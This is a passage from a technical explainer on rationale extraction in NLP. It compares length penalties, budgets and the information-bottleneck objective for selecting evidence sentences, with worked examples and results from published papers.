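The penalty for ten isolated words is more than three times the penalty for a ten-word sentence. But the continuity term also makes the penalty lower for sentences 4 and 5 than for sentences 4 and 9, although sentence 5 only gives the location of the second act. To offset this, sentence 9 has to reduce the squared error by 0.0012 more than sentence 5 does. That is probably easy here, but the term raises the penalty on the right selection whenever the evidence is spread across a text.

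The weight λ₁ is the penalty for each selected word. Suppose sentence 4 reduces the squared error by 0.2, sentence 9 reduces it by a further 0.02, and sentence 10 by a further 0.002. Ignoring the continuity penalty, selecting a ten-word sentence adds 10λ₁ to the loss. If λ₁ is 0.0001, each sentence adds 0.001, and all three are worth selecting because they reduce the error by more than that. At 0.0003, sentence 10 is no longer worth selecting, and at 0.003 only sentence 4 is.

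Nobody knows these reductions before training, and they change as the predictor improves, so the user sets the penalty weight λ₁ and finds out the length afterwards. Lei and colleagues had to tune λ₁ until their two kinds of selector chose similar amounts of text and could be compared fairly. A weight that works for one task is also a poor guide to the next. For the AskUbuntu questions, where the training loss measures similarity between questions, they tried values from 0.008 to 0.015, at least twenty times as high as those for the beer reviews.

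A fixed penalty per unit of length lets the rationale's length vary with the amount of evidence in the text. If a review has three informative complaints, including all three can improve the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty, while a review with one clear verdict gets a shorter rationale.

### Setting a target

Bastings and colleagues let the user choose the length, and the training procedure sets the penalty's weight. They first replace the penalty on a sampled mask with its average over all masks, which they can calculate exactly if the selector decides on each word separately. The same calculation works for the sentences in the ferry review. If three sentences have selection probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and the other seven have 0.05 each, the expected number of selected sentences is the sum of the probabilities, 2.35, and the expected number of changes in the mask is about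 3.6. Gradient descent can adjust both numbers directly.

They then use Lagrangian relaxation, a standard way of turning a constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

max over λ, min over the networks' weights: prediction error + λ(R − r)

R is the expected selection rate, and r is the target. Training adjusts the networks' weights to reduce this total and the multiplier λ to increase it. For the ferry review, R is 0.235. With a target of 0.2, R − r is positive, so λ rises and the penalty for selecting text increases. If R then falls to 0.15, λ falls too. It can become negative, and selecting more text then lowers the total. λ stops changing only when the selection rate matches the target.

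On the beer reviews, this gave exactly the selection rates that Bastings and colleagues specified. It was less exact for attention links between two sentences, where a target of 10% produced 8.5%. In the beer experiments, the multiplier controlled only length, and the researchers still chose the continuity weight by hand from four values.

The whole training set shares one multiplier, so the target applies to the average text, and a long rationale for one review can balance a short one for another. When Guerreiro and Martins trained HardKuma models with this method, they also had to tune the settings of both the model and the multiplier for each dataset. Even then, the average selection rate over five runs ranged from 12% to 19% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and from 0% (nothing selected) to 17% on the beer reviews.

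Shiyu Chang and colleagues took a simpler route in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), with a fixed penalty on the distance from a chosen rate s. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, give it as

λ₁ | ‖m‖/l − s | + λ₂ Σ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|,

where l is the length of the text. With s = 0.2 and the ferry review's ten sentences, the first term is zero for two selected sentences and 0.1λ₁ for either one or three. Selecting all ten costs 0.8λ₁, and selecting none costs 0.2λ₁, so the penalty discourages both extremes.

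The weight λ₁ still matters. If it is 1, a third sentence adds a penalty of 0.1, far more than the 0.002 by which sentence 10 reduces the loss in the example above. If it is 0.01, the penalty is 0.001, so exceeding the target reduces the total loss. In practice, the average length can come very close to the target. Liu and colleagues trained the basic select-then-predict model with this penalty on three aspects of the beer reviews, aiming for selection rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. All nine results were within 0.7 percentage points of the intended rate. These are averages over the test reviews, so individual rationales may have been much longer or shorter.

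Paranjape and colleagues use a one-sided penalty, λ max(0, ‖m‖ − π), in a baseline they call Sparse Norm-C. Here ‖m‖ is the share of selected sentences and π is the limit. With π = 0.2, selecting three sentences from the ferry review adds a penalty of 0.1λ, and selecting two or fewer adds none. Below the limit, only the prediction error affects the length, so the model can select just one sentence when one is enough. The average selection rate can settle well below the limit, so π is not strictly a target. Their own method instead penalises the KL divergence between each sentence's selection probability and π.

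Both one-sided and ordinary length penalties were sensitive to their weight, λ. Paranjape and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 1 for these baselines but could leave the weight on the KL penalty at 1.

### Fixed budgets

The most direct way to control length is to rank the words or sentences and take the top k. Paranjape and colleagues do this at test time with every method they compare, taking a fixed share π of the sentences so that the selection depends only on the ranking. They do so because random draws make comparisons unreliable and because a method could otherwise improve its results just by rescaling its probabilities.

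The drawback, as with FRESH, is that the rationale's length cannot adjust to the amount of evidence. If sentence 9 of the ferry review had been about the harbour, a model with a 20% share would still have to select a second sentence, perhaps one with a selection probability of only 0.3. Any variation in length that the selector learned in training is lost.

Guerreiro and Martins compared FRESH's two selection rules, separate words and one continuous passage, on models trained with REINFORCE. On IMDb film reviews, the top-scoring words gave an average F1 of 0.84 for the predicted labels, compared with 0.65 for the best continuous passage. But on the beer reviews, continuous passages agreed better with human annotations, with a token F1 of 0.35 compared with 0.19 for separate words. The annotators had marked whole sentences, which gives continuous passages an advantage.

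Imposing a length budget only at test time can hurt a model that was trained without a fixed rationale length. Guerreiro and Martins found that HardKuma performed well only with its own selection rule, and their version reached an F1 of 0.80 on the Treebank. The fixed length may therefore explain part of HardKuma's poor result in the comparison by Jain and colleagues, though the two groups also tuned their models differently.

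SPECTRA, the method of Guerreiro and Martins, applies the budget during training as well. The selector gives each word a score sᵢ, and an optimisation step then finds the mask that maximises

Σ sᵢmᵢ + Σ rᵢ mᵢmᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ mᵢ², with Σ mᵢ ≤ B.

The second sum adds a bonus rᵢ for selecting two neighbours, and B is the budget. The squared term allows fractional mask entries, so gradients can pass through the mask. The method uses no random sampling, so the same scores always give the same mask.

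In an example with the ferry review, the budget is two sentences, sentence 4 scores 1.4, sentence 9 scores 1.1, sentence 10 scores 0.5 and the rest score below zero. If the neighbour bonus is zero, the solution subtracts the same amount from every score and clips the results to between 0 and 1. Subtracting 0.3 gives these three sentences entries of 1, 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to two. If the score of sentence 9 rises by 0.1, its entry rises to 0.85 and the entry of sentence 10 falls to 0.15, because the entries must still add up to two.

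The guarantee limits the sum of the entries but not the number of sentences. In this example the entries add up to two, but three sentences reach the predictor, one at a fifth of its strength. Sentence 10 would drop out completely if sentences 4 and 9 each outscored it by at least 1. The budget is also only a maximum, and sentences with negative scores stay out even when there is room, unless a neighbour bonus makes up for the score.

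SPECTRA finds the best mask with a version of the Viterbi algorithm, which goes through the text word by word and tracks how much of the budget each partial selection has used. The amount of computation is proportional to the length of the text times the budget.

Guerreiro and Martins ran each method five times. On hotel reviews, SPECTRA predicted labels with an average F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.90 for HardKuma and 0.66 for REINFORCE with top-k selection. Sparsemax, an attention method with no control over length, reached 0.89 and did slightly better than SPECTRA on the Treebank. SPECTRA's budget therefore improved accuracy little over other deterministic methods.

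It helped more with agreement on the beer reviews, where SPECTRA's token F1 averaged 0.61 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, while HardKuma's averaged 0.37 and ranged from 0 to 0.90. But on the hotel reviews, HardKuma's rationales matched people's better, at 0.52 compared with SPECTRA's 0.37.

A tight budget can reduce accuracy. Guerreiro and Martins also used SPECTRA to select links between the words of two sentences, for a task in which the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. In one version, the predictor could use the first sentence only through these links. Limiting the predictor to four links lowered F1 from 0.85 to 0.82 on the SNLI dataset, and limiting it to six lowered F1 from 0.73 to 0.68 on MNLI.

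### What each method can deliver

Suppose one ten-sentence review has a single verdict sentence and another has three, and the user asks for 20% of the sentences. The table shows how many sentences each method could select from the two reviews if it worked as intended.

| Method | What the target applies to | Sentences selected | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per word | No target | 1 and 3 | Fixed, and determines the length |
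| Lagrangian target | The average over texts | 1 and 3 | Adjusts during training |
| Distance from s | Each text, approximately | 2 and 2 | Fixed, and must be high enough |
| Sparse Norm-C | Each text, as an approximate maximum | 1 and 2 | Fixed, and must be high enough |
| Top k at test time | Each text, exactly | 2 and 2 | None at test time |
| SPECTRA | Each text, as a maximum for the sum of the mask entries | 1 and 2 | None |

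Only the first two methods can give both reviews a rationale of the right length, but they offer the least certainty about how long any single rationale will be. A strict limit per text suits an application with room for only two sentences on the screen. An average target makes more sense for a collection in which the amount of evidence varies widely.

The user also has to choose the selection rate, and a poor choice can make a good selector score badly. In the beer reviews that Liu and colleagues used for testing, annotators had marked 18.5% of the words as relevant to appearance. A model that selects 10% of the words can recover at most about 55% of the marked text. The basic model's token F1 for appearance was 48.8% at a selection rate of about 10%, 72.1% at 20% and 65.7% at 30%.

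## The information-bottleneck objective, derived step by step

Under a length penalty or budget, ten words about the harbour count the same as ten words about the script. The information bottleneck instead limits how much the rationale reveals about the review, so in principle it can penalise two ten-word sentences differently. Paranjape and colleagues derive their training objective from the information bottleneck, but they drop the term that would make those penalties differ.

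### The principle

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) wanted a general definition of the relevant part of a signal. In one of their examples, a transcript of speech takes far fewer bits than a recording and keeps everything needed to recognise the words, but identifying the speaker requires other features of the sound. In the older theory of lossy compression, the user must specify in advance how bad each kind of loss is. Tishby and colleagues instead let a second variable, Y, determine what is relevant; for a film review, Y is the label.

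Let X be the review and Z a compressed version of it. The information bottleneck chooses Z to minimise

I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y).

I(X;Z) is the information Z keeps about the text, and I(Z;Y) is the information it keeps about the label. The weight β sets how many bits about the text are worth keeping for one bit about the label. Z depends on the label only through the text, so I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

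The four short reviews from the definition of mutual information show how this works. The script is either "dull" or "a delight", and each review has a different plot.

| Rationale | I(X;Z) in bits | I(Z;Y) in bits | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The sentence about the script | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| The sentence about the plot | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |
| The whole review | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |

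The plot sentence also determines the label, because it identifies the review in this tiny collection. But it reveals one bit of information unrelated to the label as well, so the script sentence is always the better rationale. If β is below 1, the best choice is to keep nothing.

Tishby and colleagues found an exact formal solution and an algorithm that approaches it step by step. However, they assume that the joint probabilities of X and Y are known, and nobody can list the probability of every possible film review.

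### Two bounds that a network can compute

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both terms with bounds that a neural network can estimate from examples. They maximise I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z), which moves β from I(Z;Y) to I(X;Z). A larger β now means more compression, whereas in the formula of Tishby and colleagues it means less. The two values are reciprocals, so β = 4 in the older formula corresponds to β = 0.25 in the newer one. Paranjape and colleagues give the older formula and then a loss based on the newer one, using β in both. From here on, β multiplies the compression term.

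The label term is I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). Computing H(Y|Z) requires p(y|z), the true probability of each label given the rationale, which is unknown. The predictor's output q(y|z) can stand in for it. The average of −log q(y|z) over the actual labels is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a classifier. It exceeds H(Y|Z) by the average KL divergence between p(y|z) and q(y|z), which is never negative. Therefore

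I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)].

Suppose 90% of the reviews with a certain rationale are negative, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label. A predictor that outputs 0.95 for "negative" has a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits, so an estimate based on it understates the information in the rationale by 0.03 bits. H(Y) depends only on the data, so dropping it from the objective doesn't affect training.

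The compression term is an average KL divergence:

I(X;Z) = Eₓ KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here p(z|x) is the probability of the rationale z for one review, and p(z) is its overall probability across all reviews. Computing p(z) would again require every possible review, so Alemi and colleagues replace it with a distribution r(z) of their own choosing. This gives

Eₓ KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)).

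The last term is never negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on I(X;Z). The bound is exact when r(z) equals p(z). In the four-review example, with the script sentence as the rationale, p(z) gives each version of the sentence a probability of 0.5, and setting r(z) equal to p(z) gives the correct value of 1 bit. If r(z) instead gives "dull" a probability of 0.8 and "a delight" 0.2, the bound rises to 1.32 bits.

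The bound holds only if r(z) is the same for every review. Otherwise one could set r(z) equal to p(z|x) for each review, and the average divergence would be zero even though the rationale carries 1 bit.

Putting the two bounds together gives the loss to minimise:

E[−log q(y|z)] + β Eₓ KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)).

Alemi and colleagues use a list of random numbers for Z. A network outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, the model draws Z from it, and r(z) is a standard normal distribution. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this method lowered the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. Once the weight β rose above about 0.01, errors increased sharply, because Z then carried less than the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits.

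A list of 256 random numbers is no use as a rationale, though.

### Replacing the numbers with a mask

Paranjape and colleagues define the rationale as Z = m ⊙ x. The selector assigns sentence j a probability θⱼ, and the model draws each mask entry mⱼ independently from a Bernoulli(θⱼ) distribution.

The fixed distribution for comparison also selects each sentence independently, but with the same probability π for every sentence of every review. This is the sparse prior. The resulting loss is

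E[−log q(y | m ⊙ x)] + β Σⱼ KL(Bernoulli(θⱼ) ‖ Bernoulli(π)),

with

KL(Bernoulli(θ) ‖ Bernoulli(π)) = θ log(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log((1 − θ)/(1 − π)).

The cross-entropy term is an average over masks sampled from the selector, and Gumbel-softmax provides an estimate of its gradient during training. The KL term has an exact formula, so computing it requires no sampling.

Alemi and colleagues introduced r(z) to approximate the true distribution of Z. Paranjape and colleagues instead hold the prior fixed, so that training moves the selector's average behaviour towards it. They suggest setting π to the share of text that people mark as rationales, or tuning it when no such figure exists. In practice they tried values from 0.05 to 0.50 and chose between them by agreement with human rationales. For film reviews they chose 0.40, although annotators had marked only about 9% of the words, so π is better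 understood as a setting than as an estimate of how much text people mark.

### The selector and the predictor

Both networks start from BERT-base and accept up to 512 tokens. For each sentence, the selector concatenates BERT's final vectors for the first and last tokens, and a linear layer converts the result into the logit of θⱼ.

The predictor is a second BERT. In each layer, every token collects information from other tokens according to attention weights. Each layer has several sets of these weights, called heads, which work in parallel. The mask has to apply to every head in every layer. Otherwise, a later layer could collect information from the unselected words. A final linear layer computes the label from the vector of a special token at the start of the input.

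The published paper defines zⱼ as the mask entry multiplied by the sentence's representation, and it writes that representation with the same symbol as the selector's sentence vectors. Taken literally, this would let hidden text reach the predictor, because the selector's vector for sentence 4 already contains information about the rest of the review. The May 2020 preprint by Paranjape and colleagues explains more clearly that the predictor applies the mask to the input text and then computes its own vectors from the masked text.

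When a dataset pairs each document with a question, the model never masks the question, so the predictor always receives it along with the selected sentences.

### The missing charge for the text

The steps from the general loss to the one with masks are in the appendix of the paper, and they do not all hold. The upper bound requires a prior that is the same for every review. The appendix instead gives the prior for sentence j as

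r(zⱼ|x) = (1 − π)δ(zⱼ) + πδ(zⱼ − xⱼ),

where δ(zⱼ) puts all the probability on an empty entry and δ(zⱼ − xⱼ) puts all of it on the actual sentence. This prior depends on x. It already contains the text of the review and leaves only the mask uncertain, so comparing the selector with it measures nothing about the content of the selected sentences.

This may be a slip in the notation. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Information Bottleneck for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, the slides for their conference talk, describe the prior as containing no information about x. The algebra that follows in the appendix also fits a prior without access to the review. Such a prior leaves the entry empty with probability 1 − π and otherwise draws a sentence at random from the sentences that could appear there. If p(xⱼ) is the probability of drawing the actual sentence, the divergence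 becomes

(1 − θⱼ) log((1 − θⱼ)/(1 − π)) + θⱼ log(θⱼ/(πp(xⱼ))) = KL(Bernoulli(θⱼ) ‖ Bernoulli(π)) − θⱼ log p(xⱼ).

The appendix has p(x) where this formula has p(xⱼ), but the result has the same form. Real sentences depend on one another, so drawing each one separately loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

The extra term, −θⱼ log p(xⱼ), is a penalty on the selected text that is larger for less predictable sentences. In the four-review example, the script sentence has two equally likely versions, so the penalty for selecting it is 1 bit. The plot sentence has four, so its penalty is 2 bits. The mask part of the formula penalizes both sentences equally, so only the extra term reproduces the preference for the script sentence.

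To remove this term, Paranjape and colleagues first argue that if θⱼ and log p(x) are uncorrelated, the average of −θⱼ log p(x) is πH(X), where H(X) is the entropy of the input. They then drop πH(X) from the training objective because it does not depend on the selector's weights.

The lack of correlation gives only H(X) times the mean of θⱼ. This equals πH(X) only if the mean selection rate is π, but the objective is supposed to control that rate, and there is no reason for it to equal π before training. Trained selectors came close to π on average, but this does not justify dropping the term during training. The derivative of −θⱼ log p(xⱼ) with respect to θⱼ is −log p(xⱼ), which is positive whatever the average rate, so the term always pushes selection probabilities down.

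The assumption that selection and probability are uncorrelated is also doubtful. Given two equally informative sentences, a selector trained on the full bound would choose the more predictable one, which would create a correlation. The assumption therefore rules out the behaviour that distinguishes an information limit from a length limit.

The missing term is large. The rest of this section uses natural logarithms, so information is measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). If a language model uses about 4 nats per word, which is plausible for ordinary prose, a ten-word sentence takes about 40 nats. When π is 0.2, selecting the sentence with probability 0.9 contributes 36 nats for the text and 1.15 nats for the mask.

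There is a practical reason to leave the term out. When half of the reviews are negative, the label carries at most 0.69 nats of information. With β = 1, the full bound would add a penalty of 40 nats for selecting a ten-word sentence, so the selector would learn to select nothing. To avoid this, β would have to be below about 0.017, and the method would also need a good model of the text. Dropping the term makes the method simple and usable, but the remaining expression is no longer an upper bound on I(X;Z).

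### What the remaining penalty limits

The information in a rationale has two sources, the positions of the selected sentences and their words:

I(X;Z) = I(X;M) + I(X;Z|M).

I(X;M) is what the mask alone reveals about the review. I(X;Z|M) is what the selected text reveals to someone who already knows the mask. The remaining penalty bounds only the information in the mask, because averaging it over reviews gives

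I(X;M) + KL(p(m) ‖ r(m)),

where p(m) is the overall distribution of the selector's masks and r(m) is the sparse prior.

Paranjape and colleagues acknowledge that a mask of all ones is independent of the review yet passes on the whole text. They keep π low so that selecting everything incurs a large penalty. This works, but the penalty comes entirely from KL(p(m) ‖ r(m)), since an all-ones mask carries no information about the review. The corresponding term in the bound of Alemi and colleagues is an unwanted error that a better choice of r(z) would reduce, whereas here it controls the length of the rationale.

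A low π also limits the content indirectly, since two sentences usually reveal less than ten do. But the penalty does not depend on which sentences are selected.

### The penalty for the ferry review

The figures in the table are calculations from the formula, in nats, with π = 0.2 and β = 1.

| Selection probabilities | Expected number of sentences | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All ten sentences at 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
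| Sentence 4 at 0.9, sentence 9 at 0.8, sentence 10 at 0.3, the rest at 0.05 | 2.35 | 2.66 |
| Sentences 4 and 9 at 0.9, the rest at 0.05 | 2.2 | 3.04 |
| Sentences 4 and 9 for certain | 2 | 5.00 |
| Sentences 2 and 7 for certain | 2 | 5.00 |
| No sentences, for certain | 0 | 2.23 |
| All ten sentences, for certain | 10 | 16.09 |

The penalty is 5.00 nats when the selector chooses the two right sentences with certainty, and zero when it chooses sentences at random. The penalty is even higher for the two right sentences than for an empty rationale. Only the cross-entropy can make the selector choose sentences 4 and 9 over sentences 2 and 7.

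Rearranging the formula shows where these numbers come from. For a review of n sentences,

Σⱼ KL = n ln(1/(1 − π)) + ln((1 − π)/π) Σⱼ θⱼ − Σⱼ H(θⱼ),

where H(θⱼ) is the entropy of one mask entry. The three parts are a constant, a price for each expected sentence and a discount for uncertainty. With π = 0.2, the constant is 2.23 and the price is ln 4, or 1.39. Two expected sentences therefore cost 5.00 before the discount. If all ten probabilities are 0.2, each entry has an entropy of 0.50, and the discount cancels the whole cost.

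For a certain choice, every H(θⱼ) is zero and the penalty is

constant + ‖m‖ ln((1 − π)/π),

with ‖m‖ as the number of selected sentences. This is an ordinary length penalty, like the price per word of Lei and colleagues, with π setting the price. At π = 0.1 a sentence costs 2.20 nats, and at 0.4 it costs 0.41. At 0.5 the price is zero, and above that the penalty rewards longer rationales, so it makes sense that Paranjape and colleagues assume a π below 0.5. Among certain choices, the cheapest is to select nothing. The pull towards a rate of 20% exists only when the selector's choices are random.

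Masks with the same penalty can also carry very different amounts of information. Suppose a selector always chooses two sentences with certainty. If they are always the fourth and the ninth, the mask carries no information about the review. If the positions vary so that all 45 possible pairs are equally common, the mask carries ln 45, or 3.81 nats. The penalty is 5.00 in both cases. Signaling a binary label through the positions alone takes only 0.69 nats, far less than 3.81.

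### The pull towards π

The derivative of the penalty with respect to one selection probability is

ln(θ/(1 − θ)) − ln(π/(1 − π)),

the logit of θ minus the logit of π. For π = 0.2 this is 3.58 at θ = 0.9, zero at 0.2 and −1.56 at 0.05. The penalty therefore lowers probabilities above π and raises those below it. An ordinary length penalty has a constant derivative and always pushes the probability down.

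If sentence 7, about the harbour, neither helps nor harms the prediction, only the penalty affects its selection probability, which settles at 0.2 rather than zero. With eight such sentences in the ferry review, an average of 1.6 would reach the predictor in each training draw.

One can also calculate how far a useful sentence moves away from π. Let Δ be the amount by which including the sentence reduces the average cross-entropy, with the other probabilities held fixed. The loss is lowest when

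logit θ = logit π + Δ/β.

Suppose sentence 4 reduces the cross-entropy by 0.6 nats, close to the 0.69 available on average for a balanced binary label. Its best probability is then only 0.31 with β = 1, but 0.99 with β = 0.1. To reach the 0.9 of the running example with β = 1, the sentence would have to reduce the cross-entropy by 3.58 nats, which is possible only if the predictor would give the correct label a probability of less than 3% without it.

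Under the printed formula, the β of 1 that Paranjape and colleagues use should leave the selector with quite low confidence during training. This need not hurt the final rationale, because their model uses only the ranking of sentences at test time, and a selector that outputs 0.31 for a verdict and 0.2 for filler still ranks them correctly. The code may also average the penalty over sentences instead of summing it. For a ten-sentence review, averaging would have the same effect as summing with β = 0.1, so the value of β alone does not show how confident the trained selectors were.

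Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, apply the same two bounds to graphs, such as molecules, using Bernoulli masks that randomly drop connections. They describe their method as limiting information through randomness, without constraining the size of the selection. Irrelevant connections stay random, while the probability of keeping relevant ones approaches 1, and these form the explanation. This description fits the formula better than the idea of removing useless text does. It also suggests that each sentence's probability is worth showing to users, since a list of the top 20% doesn't show whether the selector gave those sentences much higher probabilities than the rest.

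*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) applies the same penalty to time series, on the grounds that it directly penalizes the mask's size and entropy. In the rearranged formula, the penalty does increase with the mask's size if the prior probability is below one half, but it decreases as each entry's entropy given the input increases.

### What happens when the model learns π

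The πH(X) term is constant only while π is fixed, so the loss must include it once training can change π. In an appendix experiment, Paranjape and colleagues made π a trainable parameter and compared the loss with and without this term. They could not compute H(X) directly, so they replaced it with a constant that they set by hand.

The table shows results on the validation data. Task F1 is the F1 score for the predicted labels.

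| Dataset and loss | Selection rate | Task F1 | IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews, without πH(X) | 0.98 | 91.0 | 24.2 |
| Movie Reviews, with πH(X) | 0.45 | 87.0 | 25.6 |
| FEVER, without πH(X) | 0.96 | 88.5 | 36.2 |
| FEVER, with πH(X) | 0.14 | 85.6 | 45.7 |

Without the term, the selector passed almost the whole text to the predictor, because the total KL penalty is smallest when π equals the average of the selection probabilities. If the selector raises all its probabilities to help the predictor, π rises with them. When the probabilities and π all reach 1, the KL penalty is zero and the predictor has the whole text.

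The πH(X) term penalizes raising π. It keeps π slightly below the average selection probability, so the KL penalty keeps lowering that probability until the loss of accuracy balances the penalty. The resulting selection rates were fairly close to the values of π that the researchers had chosen by tuning, 0.40 for film reviews and 0.20 for FEVER.

The constant that replaces H(X) determines how strongly training pushes π down, so the learned length depends on that choice. Paranjape and colleagues compare the constant to the weight on an ordinary length penalty. The true entropy would be too large to use here. At 4 nats per word, a 100-word review would have an entropy of about 400 nats, enough to drive π almost to zero.

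The main version of the method avoids the problem because the user fixes π. In the full bound, the term that penalizes selecting text would limit the selection rate. Without that term, the user's choice of π sets the limit, and the KL penalty enforces it.

### Keeping the charge for content

Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, keep the term that Paranjape and colleagues dropped. They select parts of images with masks of zeros and ones. To estimate the overall probability of a masked image, they train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. A selected pixel adds more to the penalty if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly, so the penalty depends on how unpredictable the selected content is as well as on how much is selected.

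Zhmoginov and colleagues tested this on images that contained several handwritten digits, where only the smallest digit determined the label. In most images the mask hid nearly everything except the area around that digit. Test accuracy in most runs was about 95% with two digits and 90% with four. The mask selected the whole image when β was too low and nothing when it was too high, so they had to adjust β during training, or switch off part of the gradient, to keep the information term within a chosen range. Users of the method therefore still set a budget, though in units of information instead of a share of the input. They also point out a weakness of the method, which is that the shape of the mask can reveal the label.

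For text, a pre-trained language model can supply the missing probabilities. *Reasoning as Compression* (Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi, 2026) uses one to shorten the reasoning that language models write before an answer. This reasoning is newly written, so it is not a rationale in the sense used here, but the compression term has the same form. Each token adds −log Q to this term, where Q is the probability that a separate, frozen language model assigns to the token given the preceding ones. The frozen model is not given the original question, which keeps the upper bound valid.

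Massoli and colleagues prove that their penalty becomes an ordinary length penalty if Q gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each token in the rationale adds ln V to the penalty, regardless of what it contributes. For certain choices, the penalty of Paranjape and colleagues also becomes a length penalty, and each sentence in the rationale adds ln((1 − π)/π).

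On DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model for mathematical reasoning, the mild version of the content-based penalty shortened the reasoning by about 24% and raised average accuracy by 1.5 points. A method based on length alone lost 13.8 points on one set of competition problems, but it also compressed the text strongly, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of basing the penalty on content.

The standard information bottleneck assumes that all the predictor's information about the input comes through Z. In the datasets with questions, the predictor also has the question, so the relevant quantity is the information that Z adds about the answer once the question is known, I(Z;Y|question). This changes only the interpretation of the label term in Paranjape and colleagues' loss. Their predictor already receives the question along with the rationale, so its cross-entropy bounds the conditional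 quantity in the same way as before.

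## What the information-bottleneck objective achieved in experiments

Paranjape and colleagues compared their objective with ordinary length penalties on six datasets: five from ERASER (Movie Reviews, FEVER, MultiRC, BoolQ and Evidence Inference) and the appearance ratings from BeerAdvocate. Every model in the main comparison uses BERT-base, and the test scores are averages over five random starting points. The documents in BoolQ and Evidence Inference are far too long for BERT, so the researchers first chose the passage that best matched the words of the question.

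Two of the baselines have no selector. One reads the full text, and the other trains and predicts only on passages that people marked as rationales. The other three are select-then-predict models that differ from the bottleneck model only in their length term. One has no length term, Sparse Norm penalises every selected sentence, and Sparse Norm-C applies a penalty only when the selected share of sentences exceeds a limit π. At test time, all the select-then-predict models give the predictor the top-scoring share π of the sentences.

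### Predicting the label

The table gives F1 scores for the predicted labels, with each label weighted by how often it occurs.

| Dataset | Human-marked text | Full text | No length term | Sparse Norm | Sparse Norm-C | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 91.8 | 89.5 | 82.8 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| MultiRC | 76.6 | 66.8 | 60.1 | 59.7 | 61.7 | 62.1 |
| Movie Reviews | 97.0 | 91.0 | 78.2 | 78.6 | 81.8 | 84.0 |
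| BoolQ | 85.9 | 65.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 63.7 | 65.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 71.7 | 52.1 | 43.0 | 38.9 | 44.7 | 46.3 |

The bottleneck model did better than Sparse Norm-C on every task, by 0.4 to 2.2 points. On BeerAdvocate, its squared error was 0.016, compared with 0.018 for Sparse Norm-C and 0.015 for the full text. On every ERASER task except BoolQ, the bottleneck model recovered less than a quarter of the points that Sparse Norm-C lost relative to the full text. Paranjape and colleagues report that their model came within 10% of the full-text model, but the gap on Evidence Inference is 11%.

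The reliability of differences this size is hard to judge because the results come without standard deviations. The researchers saw scores vary by up to 0.5 points between graphics processors, which is more than the gain on MultiRC. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, list only 200 reviews in the Movie Reviews test set, so a gap of 2.2 points there amounts to four or five reviews. Paranjape and colleagues also report validation scores of 86.5 in one table and 81.5 in another for what appears to be the same bottleneck model on Movie Reviews. Still, the bottleneck was ahead of Sparse Norm-C in both tables, and a win on all six datasets is unlikely to be luck alone.

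The bottleneck objective also outperformed Sparse Norm-C after two changes to the model. When the models selected words instead of sentences, the bottleneck scored 93.5 on Movie Reviews and 65.6 on MultiRC, compared with 92.0 and 64.3 for Sparse Norm-C. The second change replaced the yes-or-no draws with the Kumaraswamy distribution that Bastings and colleagues used. On FEVER, this raised Sparse Norm-C from 83.3 to 84.9, about the same gain as switching to the bottleneck penalty, which scored 84.7 with the original draws. Using both the bottleneck and the new distribution gave 85.6.

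On every task, a predictor given only the human-marked passages did better than one given the full text. (The validation scores for BoolQ are close to the test scores for Evidence Inference, and vice versa, so one of the two tables has probably swapped them, but the comparison holds either way.) The problem was therefore that the selectors did not find those passages, not that the inputs were short. On Evidence Inference they often could not find them, since only 51.8% of the passages chosen beforehand contained any marked text.

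Paranjape and colleagues conclude that length terms consistently help. Sparse Norm-C and the bottleneck did improve label prediction on all five ERASER tasks, but Sparse Norm did worse than no length term on MultiRC and Evidence Inference. The test also puts the model without a length term at a disadvantage, because its selector could pass on most of the text in training without penalty, but its predictor received only 20% to 40% of the sentences at test time.

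### Agreement with people

Each cell in this table gives token F1 followed by IOU F1. The last column is a rough estimate of the token F1 from selecting the same share of sentences at random.

| Dataset | Full text | Sparse Norm-C | Bottleneck | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 33.7 / 36.2 | 41.6 / 44.9 | 42.7 / 45.5 | 20 |
| MultiRC | 29.1 / 29.2 | 21.7 / 21.8 | 24.9 / 24.3 | 20 |
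| Movie Reviews | 35.1 / 47.3 | 22.8 / 34.4 | 27.5 / 39.6 | 28 |
| BoolQ | 11.8 / 15.0 | 10.7 / 14.3 | 12.8 / 16.5 | 10 |
| Evidence Inference | 6.4 / 9.7 | 5.1 / 8.0 | 6.9 / 10.0 | 6 |
| BeerAdvocate | 38.4 / 37.8 | 49.3 / 49.0 | 53.1 / 52.3 | 22 |

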